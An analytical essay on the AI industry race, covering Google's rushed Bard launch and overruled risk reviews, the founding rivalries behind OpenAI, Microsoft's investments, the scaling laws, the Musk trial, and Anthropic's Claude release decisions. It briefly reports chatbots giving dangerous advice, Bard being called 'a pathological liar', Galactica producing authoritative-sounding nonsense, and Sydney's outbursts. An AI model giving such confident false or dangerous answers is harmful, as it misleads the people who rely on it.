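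He may be right about the phrase, but what he did matters much more. As part of his response to ChatGPT, Google reassigned even staff from Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of its products, to help develop and release AI products, Grant and Metz reported. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, told a meeting of research and safety executives that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI. In a recording reviewed by The New York Times, Jen Gennai, who led Google's Responsible Innovation group, described the meeting to her staff. She recalled that Walker had called the work "the company priority" and asked for the executives' concerns, adding, "Let's get in line."

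By 20 January, Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products and a version of its search engine with chatbot features that year, according to a slide presentation reviewed by the New York Times. Google's managers also planned a "green lane" to speed up reviews of AI products, and the presentation included a plan to "recalibrate" the level of risk the company would accept. The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google* summarised a Bloomberg report that every Google product with more than a billion users was to get generative AI within months. One Google employee described the result as "throwing spaghetti at the wall", but a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had mainly encouraged staff to test its AI products internally.

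Google's account is hard to reconcile with its own presentation, because employees can test products internally without a new review procedure or a different tolerance for risk.

### Bard

In March 2025 WIRED, which had interviewed more than 50 staff, reported that Google gave the team building its answer to ChatGPT 100 days, moved about 100 people onto the work and had about 80,000 employees try the chatbot. If the team met that deadline with Bard's public opening on 21 March 2023, Google set the deadline in the second week of December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out.

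Google announced Bard one day before the Bing event, though the timing may have been a coincidence. The announcement went badly. In a promotional video, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken one years earlier. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than $100 billion in market value. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, called the announcement "a mini disaster" for public relations.

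The $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value was far larger than any direct harm from a chatbot's mistake about astronomy. Investors seem to have taken the mistake as evidence that Google was falling behind, and they would probably have worried if it had announced nothing. This suggests Google was under pressure to respond. But the episode also counts against rushing, because someone with more time might have checked the answer.

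Google's employees had more serious complaints. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reprints a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another said it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third thought its answers on scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people saw the message, and many agreed that the chatbot contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

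These complaints show that wide internal testing found faults, but it was less clear that the findings could delay a launch. Google scored products' readiness in several categories, and Gennai told her group in December that some compromises might be necessary. Engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias.

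In March, two reviewers from Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release in a risk evaluation. People familiar with the process told the New York Times that she removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled the evaluation. Gennai disputed this, telling the New York Times that reviewers of an experiment were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks they had missed. She told Bloomberg that she passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who decided on a limited launch with extra safeguards. WIRED later also described a shortened review and overruled objections, which Google denied.

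Reporters and Gennai disagree about whether she made Bard look safer than her reviewers thought it was, and the dispute is hard to settle without both versions of the document. Both sides agree that the reviewers thought the chatbot was not ready and that Google released it within weeks.

According to employees who spoke to Bloomberg, Google's leaders decided in December that the public might forgive a product's flaws if the company called it an experiment. OpenAI had used "research preview" in much the same way. Gennai also used the "experiment" label to argue that it was not her reviewers' place to recommend against Google's launch.

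### The merged labs and Gemini

Google's April 2023 merger of Brain and DeepMind is better evidence of a lasting change than Bard. A company can rush out a chatbot and withdraw it later, but Google had kept these two labs separate for nine years, and merging them meant reorganizing its AI research. Competition is the most likely reason for the merger, though Google had other possible reasons, such as avoiding duplicate work.

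With the merger, the contest moved from products to models. Bard had started on a small version of an existing Google model, but by December it was using Gemini. Two years later, Gemini's success led Altman to declare a code red of his own. The second view is strongest here. OpenAI would have kept training larger models anyway, but once Google had combined its labs to pursue the same goal, OpenAI had a rival with far more money and its own users.

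### The companies' defences

Microsoft argues in its defence that it brought competition to a market that badly needed it. Nadella told Patel that a more evenly divided search market would help publishers and lower prices for advertisers. He told Fortt in a CNBC interview the same day, *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*, that his priority was "not about dethroning anybody" but rethinking what search could be.

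That is a good reason for Microsoft to enter the contest. Most economists would want a company with 3% of searches to seriously challenge one with about 93%. But it does not explain why the challenge had to come so quickly, or why Microsoft needed the ethics team out of the way. Competition on price or quality helps customers, but competing by doing less testing can hurt them, because they usually can't tell how much testing a product has had.

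Microsoft also argued that it was being cautious. It limited the preview to people on a waiting list, built filters against harmful content and connected the chatbot to search results to make it more accurate. Crampton said that six years of work on ethics had let the company "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Nadella told Fortt that it was important "not to be in a lab", because developers learn from use, but that companies had to release such products safely. Much the same reasoning supported OpenAI's gradual releases. Both approaches let a company learn from a small mistake before it makes a large one, but only if it slows down when something goes wrong. By April, Microsoft was releasing new AI products every week.

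In Google's defence, Pichai told Newton and Roose that the company would be "bold and responsible". He said that Google had deliberately put a smaller model into Bard, and compared this to entering a souped-up Civic in a race against more powerful cars. He described the green lane as a way to remove bottlenecks in a large company, and said that Google's commitment to safety was unwavering. Asked whether OpenAI had been reckless to release ChatGPT when it did, he said no, and added that the argument for giving society time to adapt was reasonable.

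Some of this is persuasive. Google did release a weaker model than it could have, and it limited Bard to testers for six weeks after announcing it. The code red also removed some obstacles that weren't safeguards. A former employee told Bloomberg that Google's engineers had struggled to get access to the company's own best models, and Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager who had worked on its chatbots, saw "some positive changes" from the pressure.

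But the restraint did not last long. Pichai praised Google for holding back its more capable models, and in the same interview he said it would soon upgrade Bard to one of them, perhaps by the time the podcast came out. Bard had been open to the public for little more than a week. And if the green lane only removed bottlenecks, it is hard to see why Google's managers also needed to change how much risk they would accept.

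### Whether Google could have answered more slowly

In hindsight, Bing was hardly a threat. It had about 3% of the market when Nadella challenged Google, and The Decoder reported that it had gained no share by that autumn. Google's search revenue reached $56.56 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 15% on a year earlier, according to Big Technology, even though ChatGPT had 800 million users by then. According to CMSWire, the technology had developed more slowly than the hype suggested, which gave Google "time to adjust".

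Google's managers did not have these figures in early 2023. Chatbots also threatened Google's advertising, which brought in more than 80% of its revenue, because people who get a direct answer have less reason to click on ads. One executive told Grant and Metz that the effort was make or break for the company's future. In April, Samsung was considering making Bing the default search engine on its phones, and Google's employees reacted with "panic", according to a New York Times report quoted by Fortune. One such deal could have brought Bing many users without persuading them that it was better.

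So it was reasonable for Google to speed up its research and work on a new kind of search, but it is much less clear that it had to release Bard in March. *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Google's staff were told that month that Bard was "not search". If so, releasing it early did little to protect the search business. Google evidently could wait when it thought a product mattered enough, since it did not announce its main generative features for search until May. By then, Fortune (2023) suggested, the company wanted people to see the competition as a chess match and not as a reason for panic.

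Bard's early release also gained Google little. The first reviews were lukewarm, and many people doubted that Bard was as good as ChatGPT, according to Newton and Roose. Google's later success came from stronger models and putting them into products people already used. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reported that Gemini had reached 900 million regular users, more than twice as many as a year before. Another three months of work on Bard in the spring of 2023 would probably not have changed that.

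The best argument on the other side is that companies learn more once people are using their products. Pichai gave Newton and Roose this reason for releasing Bard when he did. In May 2026 he offered some support for it, telling Hard Fork that Google was behind in some kinds of AI coding partly because it had lacked a widely used coding product that would show it how programmers worked. A long delay can clearly set a company back. But Google could have gathered a good deal of feedback from a larger group of testers, and it already had tens of thousands of employees telling it what was wrong.

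Pichai has also suggested that Google was close to releasing a chatbot anyway. In 2025 he said that "in a different world" it would probably have launched one "maybe a few months down the line". In NDTV's fuller quotation, he said the chatbot still had a lot of issues when ChatGPT came out and that releasing it then would have been very risky. City AM reported that he thought Google had more to lose in reputation than OpenAI did.

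If he is right about the date, ChatGPT changed Google's schedule little, because Bard opened less than four months after it. That would make overruling the reviewers harder to excuse, since Google would have set their advice aside to save a few weeks. But the estimate is a recollection from a chief executive explaining why a smaller company beat him, and it fits badly with Google's behaviour before the code red. Google had had LaMDA, which could hold a conversation, for well over a year and had still not let the public try it freely.

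## The view that the race was under way before ChatGPT

Google kept LaMDA from the public, but it already led AI research, and its rivals had been reacting to it for years. People who hold this view say that ChatGPT only made the contest public. In *A.I.'s big year*, Weise and Metz saw a paradox in the quarrels among Altman, Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page. The men who said they worried most about AI were also among the keenest to build it, arguing that only they had the morals and skill to do it safely.

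### DeepMind and the founding of OpenAI

Google already had Google Brain when it bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave it two of the strongest groups in the field. DeepMind, a London lab led by Demis Hassabis, wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Nadella agreed in pre-trial testimony that Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

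In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". This is the earliest message in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection of the founders' emails and texts from Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts about it. Seven years later, Altman seems to have reasoned similarly about a rumoured chatbot from Anthropic.

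In the weeks before they launched OpenAI that December, the founders compared their plans with Google's. Musk suggested the name "Freemind", to contrast with what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach", according to Field, in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. He also thought that announcing $100 million in funding would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and told Greg Brockman to announce a billion. The nonprofit raised far less than that, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI (2024).

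On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Musk later testified that Page and Hassabis did everything they could to keep the researcher Ilya Sutskever at Google, and that Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever left. This is only Musk's account, but it suggests that Google's leaders took OpenAI seriously, at least as a competitor for staff.

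In 2026, Musk gave the jury a simpler account of OpenAI's origin: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, 2026). He said that Page had used the word for someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) placed the quarrel around 2015, but Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dated it to 2013, before Google owned DeepMind. Altman proposed the lab to Musk, in an email that did not mention Page, so the insult may explain why Musk paid for OpenAI but can't explain much more.

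Rather than talk about beating Google, Brockman told Musk he hoped OpenAI would "enter the field as a neutral group" and get people to think about humanity winning, not any one company. He was discussing how to appeal to researchers, though, and he may well have meant both this and what he added, that neutrality was the best way to become a leading lab.

### Why keeping up became expensive

Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017. Most earlier language models had to finish processing one word in a passage before starting on the next. During training, a Transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, so a lab can divide the work among many chips. Competitors were still sharing their best ideas at this stage. Google described the design openly, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it (the T stands for "transformer").

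That summer, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman to explain why chips mattered so much. He said breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers lost track of what they were doing if an experiment ran longer, so the speed of the hardware limited what they could discover. Universities had been able to keep up with Google because, until very recently, nobody could make many chips work together on a single experiment. Now companies could, so the size of their clusters mattered. He estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's lab 15,000 to 20,000.

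OpenAI learned the same lesson while training a program to play the video game Dota 2. Brockman testified that the first version ran on 16 processor cores. Every week the team doubled the number of cores, and the program got twice as good, according to The Verge's *Brockman talks Dota 2*.

A nonprofit that relied on donations was poorly suited to this kind of contest. Musk had worried as early as December 2016 that the structure was a mistake because "Sense of urgency is not as high". By January 2018 he was telling his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, agreed. Karpathy wrote that rivals could copy a published algorithm almost at once, but that an algorithm did little without the computing power to run it at scale. He thought OpenAI might even be making things worse by publishing research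 that Google could use for free.

Musk had his own reasons for giving such a bleak account. He had sought majority ownership of a for-profit OpenAI in 2017, and in 2018 he favoured attaching the lab to Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had objected that his terms could give him the "AGI dictatorship" they all feared from Hassabis. But the others did not dispute that OpenAI needed far more money, and Brockman agreed that it had to change course.

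Musk left the board in February 2018. That December, he told OpenAI's leaders that it had a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change, adding, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Three months later, OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, saying it would need many billions of dollars for computing and staff. According to the draft announcement, OpenAI would concentrate on new technology, "not commercial products", and was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a competitive race.

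### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft had its own worries about Google. On 12 June 2019, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and Bill Gates. The US government later released a heavily redacted copy of the email, with Nadella's reply, in its antitrust case against Google (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*).

Scott admitted that he had dismissed the work of OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain while they were competing at games, but he changed his mind when they applied the same computing systems to language. Microsoft had the design of Google's language model, BERT, but took about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure was not up to the job. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. Microsoft could see the results in Google's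 search answers and in the way Gmail completed sentences. Looking into the gap had made Scott "very, very worried", and he judged that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month. The email exchange is better evidence of why Microsoft invested than of when it decided to, and Confino (2024) overstates the exchange's role in writing that it would "ultimately kick-start" the company's AI investment. Altman had told Musk in March that OpenAI was discussing a multibillion-dollar investment. According to the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote the OpenAI history *Empire of AI* (2025), OpenAI researchers had flown to Seattle in April to win over Gates, the last holdout. Nadella's reply to Scott also suggests he had already decided, since he called the email a very good explanation of why he wanted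 to do the deal.

The deal shows how far the rivalry had already spread. Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI out of fear of Google, and the same fear now helped bring in one of the few companies that could afford the lab's computers.

### Scaling laws and GPT-3

By 2019, OpenAI had a rich backer and a strong hunch that larger models would be better. Dario Amodei's teams developed that hunch into something close to a formula relating a model's size to its performance.

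According to Hao, Amodei came to language models through safety research. He wanted a model that people could talk to about human values and correct with feedback, but OpenAI's first GPT was too weak for that. He and Alec Radford, who had built that model, trained larger ones, ending with GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan, Amodei and others at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models of different sizes and measured how badly each one predicted the next piece of text. The error fell along a smooth curve as they increased the number of parameters, the amount of text or the computing power, provided nothing else limited the model. The error was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the amount of computing used, so ten times as much computing cut it by about 11%, whatever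 the starting amount.

To anyone with money, the regularity of the cuts mattered more than their size, which was only 11% for ten times the effort. Spending more on research had always been a gamble on somebody having a good idea, but a lab could now train a few cheap models, extend the curve and estimate what an expensive one would achieve before paying for it. The curve also put small labs at a disadvantage, because each further 11% cut cost ten times as much as the one before. Once the method was public, poorer labs mostly lacked the budget to use it.

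The laws predicted how well a model would guess the next word, but not what it would be able to do as a result, so nobody could use them to predict when a model would become useful or dangerous.

Amodei wanted to scale up in one large step, while some colleagues argued for growing the models gradually. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips available, and Amodei proposed using all of them on a single model, at a time when researchers considered a project large if it used a few dozen. Hao reported that Amodei thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, so that it would have a lead over less careful competitors. The resulting model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.

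OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and Microsoft took an exclusive licence the same year. In 2021 Amodei and several colleagues, who had left after a dispute with OpenAI's executives, founded Anthropic and said they would put safety first. Four of the founders had co-written the scaling-law paper, so the people who best understood how to improve models by using more computing power were now split between two competing companies.

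Amodei's plan is hard to defend as a way of slowing anyone down. A lead gives a lab time for safety work only if its rivals don't speed up in response, and OpenAI showed them how to speed up by publishing the scaling laws and GPT-3's results. Hao found that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3, and that researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same.

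### What the Musk trial added

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity he had paid for into a business, with Microsoft's help. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. After three weeks of evidence, the nine jurors took two hours to find that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May and dismissed his claims. These included the one against Microsoft, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk said he would appeal.

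The jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so the outcome doesn't show how the race began. The testimony and documents are more useful for that question.

The two sides disagreed about nearly everything except the threat from Google. Musk said he had funded OpenAI to keep AI out of the wrong hands. OpenAI's lawyers said it had restructured because it needed to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Both accounts were self-serving, since fear of Google made Musk's donations look public-spirited and OpenAI's profits look unavoidable. But the founders had written about Google in the same way years before the lawsuit, which makes this part of their accounts believable.

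Some of the exhibits show more than a desire to keep up. In February 2018, Shivon Zilis, who worked with Musk and advised OpenAI, told him there was little hope of a good future "if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and urged him to find a way. Musk doubted that he could do so meaningfully. PC Gamer also quoted a private note about "race dynamics" with Hassabis that concluded "gotta get there first". It attributed the note to Altman, but the note is undated and its authorship is uncertain, so it is weak evidence.

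Newer evidence about Microsoft complicates the story in Scott's email. Its executives had doubts about OpenAI and were partly afraid of losing it to Amazon's cloud business, according to emails described in Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. A company can invest to keep a customer from a competing cloud service without caring who builds AGI first, though Microsoft probably had both motives.

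Nadella was also preparing to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI as early as April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. GeekWire reported an email from that month in which he worried that Microsoft would end up like IBM, which had relied on Microsoft as a small software supplier before Microsoft became the more important company. He testified that Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had taken scarce computing power away from its own AI teams. On 23 October 2022, still before ChatGPT's release, Musk sent Altman a press report that OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft at a valuation of nearly $20 billion, and called it a "bait and switch".

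ChatGPT's success may have made the final deal easier or larger, but it cannot have been the reason for the talks. This is the best single piece of evidence for the third view, because people often treat the $10 billion as ChatGPT's first major consequence.

### The chatbots before ChatGPT

Engineers at rival companies complained in early 2023 that ChatGPT's technology was not very new, as Roose reported in the column that Picciano reproduced. They were right. Before ChatGPT came out, Google and Meta had both shown language models that could hold a conversation or write at length, but neither company had gained much from them.

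LaMDA became briefly famous in the summer of 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said he believed it was sentient. Google rejected the claim and fired him. That August, Google began letting small groups of people try LaMDA, only in a few narrow demonstrations, such as making lists or imagining a place. The company had reasons to wait, since bad answers could embarrass it and good ones could hurt its search business.

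Meta was less cautious and put BlenderBot on a public website in August 2022, but the chatbot attracted little interest. Some OpenAI employees took its failure as a sign that ChatGPT might bore people too.

Galactica, which Meta released in mid-November, was more a tool for researchers than a chatbot. Meta had trained it on scientific papers and textbooks to help them summarise and write technical text. It sometimes wrote fluent, authoritative-sounding nonsense. Scientists objected loudly, and Meta took down the public demonstration after three days.

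ChatGPT came out two weeks later with much the same fault. OpenAI acknowledged this in its launch post and kept the chatbot online. A few months later, Google went ahead with Bard after its mistake about the telescope, and Microsoft kept Bing running after Sydney's outbursts. Galactica's errors were harder to forgive because Meta had said it would help scientists. Even so, by February 2023 Meta's competitors were accepting the kind of embarrassing errors that had led Meta to withdraw Galactica in November, because they wanted to stay in the market.

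### Whether it was the same race

Someone could accept this whole history and still deny that it was the same race. Labs that compete for researchers, chips and published results do not release their work to millions of people, and a lab that falls a few months behind loses prestige rather than customers.

Before ChatGPT, competition often gave labs a reason to keep their work private. Brockman testified that DeepMind's work on a similar game project contributed to OpenAI's decision not to share its Dota 2 technology, and Amodei wanted to build GPT-3 quickly but keep it private at first. After ChatGPT, a company that kept a good model private risked losing users and investors to one that didn't. That change matters to anyone worried about untested products, and both the green lane and the overruling of reviewers at Google came after it.

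The clearest change in spending also happened at Google. According to Hao, Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, urged colleagues after GPT-3 to pool their computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders did not take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them. At Meta, managers turned down researchers who wanted resources for large language models, and Mark Zuckerberg committed the company fully only after ChatGPT. Chinese companies had treated such models as one research project among many. Hao concluded that, even in Silicon Valley, nobody outside OpenAI's circle put unlimited money into scaling before ChatGPT. Nadella similarly said in court that Microsoft had backed OpenAI when no one else would. He had an interest in sounding brave, but his account fits the rest of the evidence.

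ChatGPT's release changed much less at OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had been building ever larger models since 2019 and had nearly finished GPT-4 when ChatGPT came out. It had been selling access to its models for more than two years, despite its earlier promise to concentrate on technology, and in 2022 its leaders were already discussing rushing releases because of Stability AI. Microsoft was negotiating its largest investment and planning a chatbot for Bing. Both companies would have been racing in 2023 even if ChatGPT had flopped like BlenderBot.

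There was a race before ChatGPT, but it was lopsided. OpenAI and Microsoft were chasing Google, while Google's leaders, apart from bidding fiercely for researchers, mostly behaved as if nobody was close behind. Google started that race, because its purchase of DeepMind made others hurry, though it does not seem to have been trying to provoke anyone. OpenAI began as a follower and started the public race in 2022, when it finally made Google hurry too.

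This weakens the defence that ChatGPT's success surprised OpenAI. The company had not planned on such a large audience, but Altman had proposed founding it to get ahead of Google, and its leaders had spent years looking for the money to do so.

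## The view that Anthropic and xAI made the race worse by joining it

Altman and Musk founded OpenAI because they feared what Google would do with AI. The founders of Anthropic and xAI likewise started their companies because they did not trust OpenAI. Before either company offered the public a product, its leader had publicly warned that racing to build AI was a bad idea.

Critics argue that Anthropic and xAI made the race worse by joining it, because a new competitor gives existing ones another reason to hurry, whatever its founder's views on speed. They also argue that founders who warned others of the danger have less excuse for adding to it than founders who saw none.

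Both founders have answered that the race was happening anyway and that it was better to have someone careful in it. Altman made a similar argument to Musk about Google in 2015. The argument may be true, but any new lab could make it, so it would justify any number of them. It is more useful to look at what each company did that a less worried one would not have done.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic's best evidence against this view is that it had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and did not release it. Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic*, a May 2024 TIME profile, that the company finished training Claude in the summer of 2022. Amodei chose to keep testing it internally, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later. Perrigo wrote that Amodei wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei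 said. "But it's not totally clear-cut."

He sounded more certain in February 2026, in a podcast interview reported by NDTV. He said Anthropic had waited to release a chatbot until another company had done so, because it was "worried that it would kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said "probably the world gained a few months", but he thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI.

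Amodei made both statements long after the race had begun, when having tried to prevent one made a company look good. Statements he and Anthropic made closer to its start are better evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, a podcast interview from March 2022, he said that Anthropic "shouldn't be racing ahead" or building far larger models than everyone else. He also thought Anthropic shouldn't stir up excitement about giant models, though he wanted its own models to be "reasonably close to state of the art" for its safety work.

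Anthropic gave its first detailed account of the decision to hold Claude back in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which it published on 8 March, six days before it launched Claude. It wrote that it had trained the first version in spring 2022 and had chosen to put safety research ahead of a public release. It explained this choice in a passage about not wanting to speed up AI progress and being careful about demonstrating what the newest models could do. Elsewhere it warned that rapid progress might set off competitive races, but it did not state outright that it had held Claude back to avoid starting one.

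So the worry about a race was probably real in 2022 and not something Amodei invented later, but it was one reason among several. At the March 2025 event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he first said that the technology was so new that the company wasn't sure how safe it was, and then that Anthropic had doubts about being the company to "kick off a race". The accounts from 2024 and 2026 put the race first.

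Accounts also differ on the length of the delay. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that it was roughly six months, but almost a year passed between the spring of 2022 and the launch. People may be counting from different versions of the model, since a lab can keep adjusting a model for months after the main training run.

Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months depends on whether Claude, if released earlier, would have had the same effect as ChatGPT. It might not have, because Anthropic was little known and BlenderBot had shown that the public could ignore a chatbot even from a very famous company. If Claude would have caught on, the world gained about three months by TIME's dating.

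Anthropic may also have brought the race forward by building Claude at all, and by about as much as it delayed the race by waiting to release the model. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* states that the company gave selected researchers access to Claude from 2022, so the model was not secret. If the anonymous accounts of ChatGPT's release are right, rumours of Claude made Altman rush ChatGPT out in November 2022, three or four months before the March launch OpenAI had been considering. Holding Claude back was still better for slowing the race than releasing it would have been.

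### Joining in March 2023

Amodei said in 2026 that Anthropic felt able to release its own model once another company had set off the arms race. In March 2023 the company had given a slightly different reason, that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI closed the rest of the gap by releasing GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released Claude.

Anthropic clearly did not cause the public rush of early 2023. Later that year, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his company "didn't cause the big acceleration", and that Google's reaction might have been ten times more important than anything else. The evidence from inside Google supports him. But a company can make a race worse without starting it, and he added that, after things changed, Anthropic "did a lot of things to stay on the frontier".

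Some people who shared Anthropic's fears about AI were immediately uneasy. One commented on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the company's March 2023 statement. An Anthropic employee had told this commenter that the company wanted to be near the front, so that its research stayed relevant, "but not at the actual front of the pack". The commenter found this strategy plausible, but was scared that OpenAI and Anthropic were already speeding up AI progress through "local races between the two of them".

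In *Anthropic*, his notes on the same statement, Andy Matuschak raised the more basic objection that the company had not discussed any of the strong incentives to go faster that its founders, funders and employees would all face. He thought that if Anthropic expected to resist those incentives, it needed to explain how. He also asked why other labs would pay attention to its safety work.

Anthropic's legal structure is a partial answer to this criticism. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a social mission against returns to investors. A separate trust, whose members own no shares, can choose some of the directors. Perrigo reported that the trust could choose one of the five directors in May 2024 and would be able to choose three by that November. Amodei said this structure gave the company more room to sacrifice profits for safety. Perrigo pointed out that the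 structure still left power with a small and unaccountable group.

The structure does not reduce how much money Anthropic needs. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected the leading models of 2024 to cost about $1 billion each, and the trend suggested $10 billion for the generation after that. Anthropic had already raised more than $7 billion, from investors including Amazon and Google. Whatever its founders think about races, a company that needs this much money has to persuade investors that it can take customers from its rivals.

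### Claude 3 and the disputed promise

Claude and Claude 2 were weaker than GPT-4, so Anthropic could release both without taking the lead. But when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic announced that the new models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest, Opus, beat its peers on most of the common tests. Perrigo wrote that by some measures it was the most capable AI system available to the public.

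Several people believed that Anthropic had promised not to do this. The best known was Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a later model, Amodei gave Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Moskovitz's own comment is no longer online, so the wording comes from people who quoted it.

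Gwern had a similar recollection of a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic planned to build models at or beyond the frontier for its research, but release only its "second-best" ones and wait for someone else to go first. Gwern thought the first two Claude models fit that policy.

Nobody has produced a public promise in these words, and even the post that reported Moskovitz's impression called it "not a hard public commitment". The fullest argument about it is in the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum post defending the release. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote there that he had talked regularly to its senior staff before joining and never heard them say this. He believed they had shared general thoughts about strategy, and that the rest was "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game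 of telephone".

Others in the discussion did not accept Hubinger's explanation, and one offered to bet heavily against it. Another had heard from a different Anthropic employee that the idea was widespread in 2022, though Hubinger thought this misrepresented what the employee had said. A forum user who asked Anthropic reported that the company denied having any policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art. According to the user, it also said it considered Claude 3 noticeably beyond the state of the art at the time.

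Investors seem to have heard something different. In a leaked pitch deck, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern saw no direct contradiction, because a lab can get far ahead in private without releasing its best work. That is logically possible, but it is hard to believe that investors would put in billions if they understood that Anthropic would never sell a better product than OpenAI's.

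It is also unclear how far Claude 3 advanced the frontier. GPT-4 was a year old when Claude 3 came out, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version of GPT-4 scored somewhat higher than the one it used for comparison. Claude 3's clearest lead was on a set of very hard science questions. It got about half of them right, while people with doctorates in the relevant field get 65% to 75%. If Anthropic promised only to avoid *meaningful* advances, it could say it kept the promise, but that would contradict its own advertising.

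This evidence shows that well-informed people, including one who had helped fund Anthropic, expected the company to stay slightly behind its competitors. It doesn't show that Amodei lied. Anthropic very likely gained support from people who believed this, and it did little to correct them before Claude 3 or to explain itself afterwards. It is fair to criticize the company for that even if every conversation was honest. Its position had certainly changed. In 2022 it held back a chatbot partly because it feared a race, and by 2024 it was advertising a model as better than its competitors'.

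### Whether safety research needs a competitor

Anthropic's main defence is that it has to build the most advanced models to study them. In 2023 it argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how the methods change as models grow. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the evidence will probably have to come from large models.

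Amodei gave Patel the example of debate, a method he and his colleagues at OpenAI wrote about in 2018, in which two models argue against each other and a person judges who is right. They hoped people could use it to supervise models on questions too hard for people to answer unaided. But when researchers tried it, the models could not argue coherently enough for anybody to judge them. Amodei said that having the idea was a very small part of the work and that the rest required better models.

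This is a good argument for studying frontier models but a much weaker one for selling them. Anthropic had a strong model in 2022 and used it for research without offering it to the public. It could not have done that for long, because somebody had to pay for the next model, but in that case the real reason for competing is to raise money for research. Amodei also conceded that one kind of safety research, mechanistic interpretability, had made a lot of progress without frontier models. It examines a model's internal workings to explain its behavior. Even there, he said, researchers had begun to use powerful models to help interpret weaker ones.

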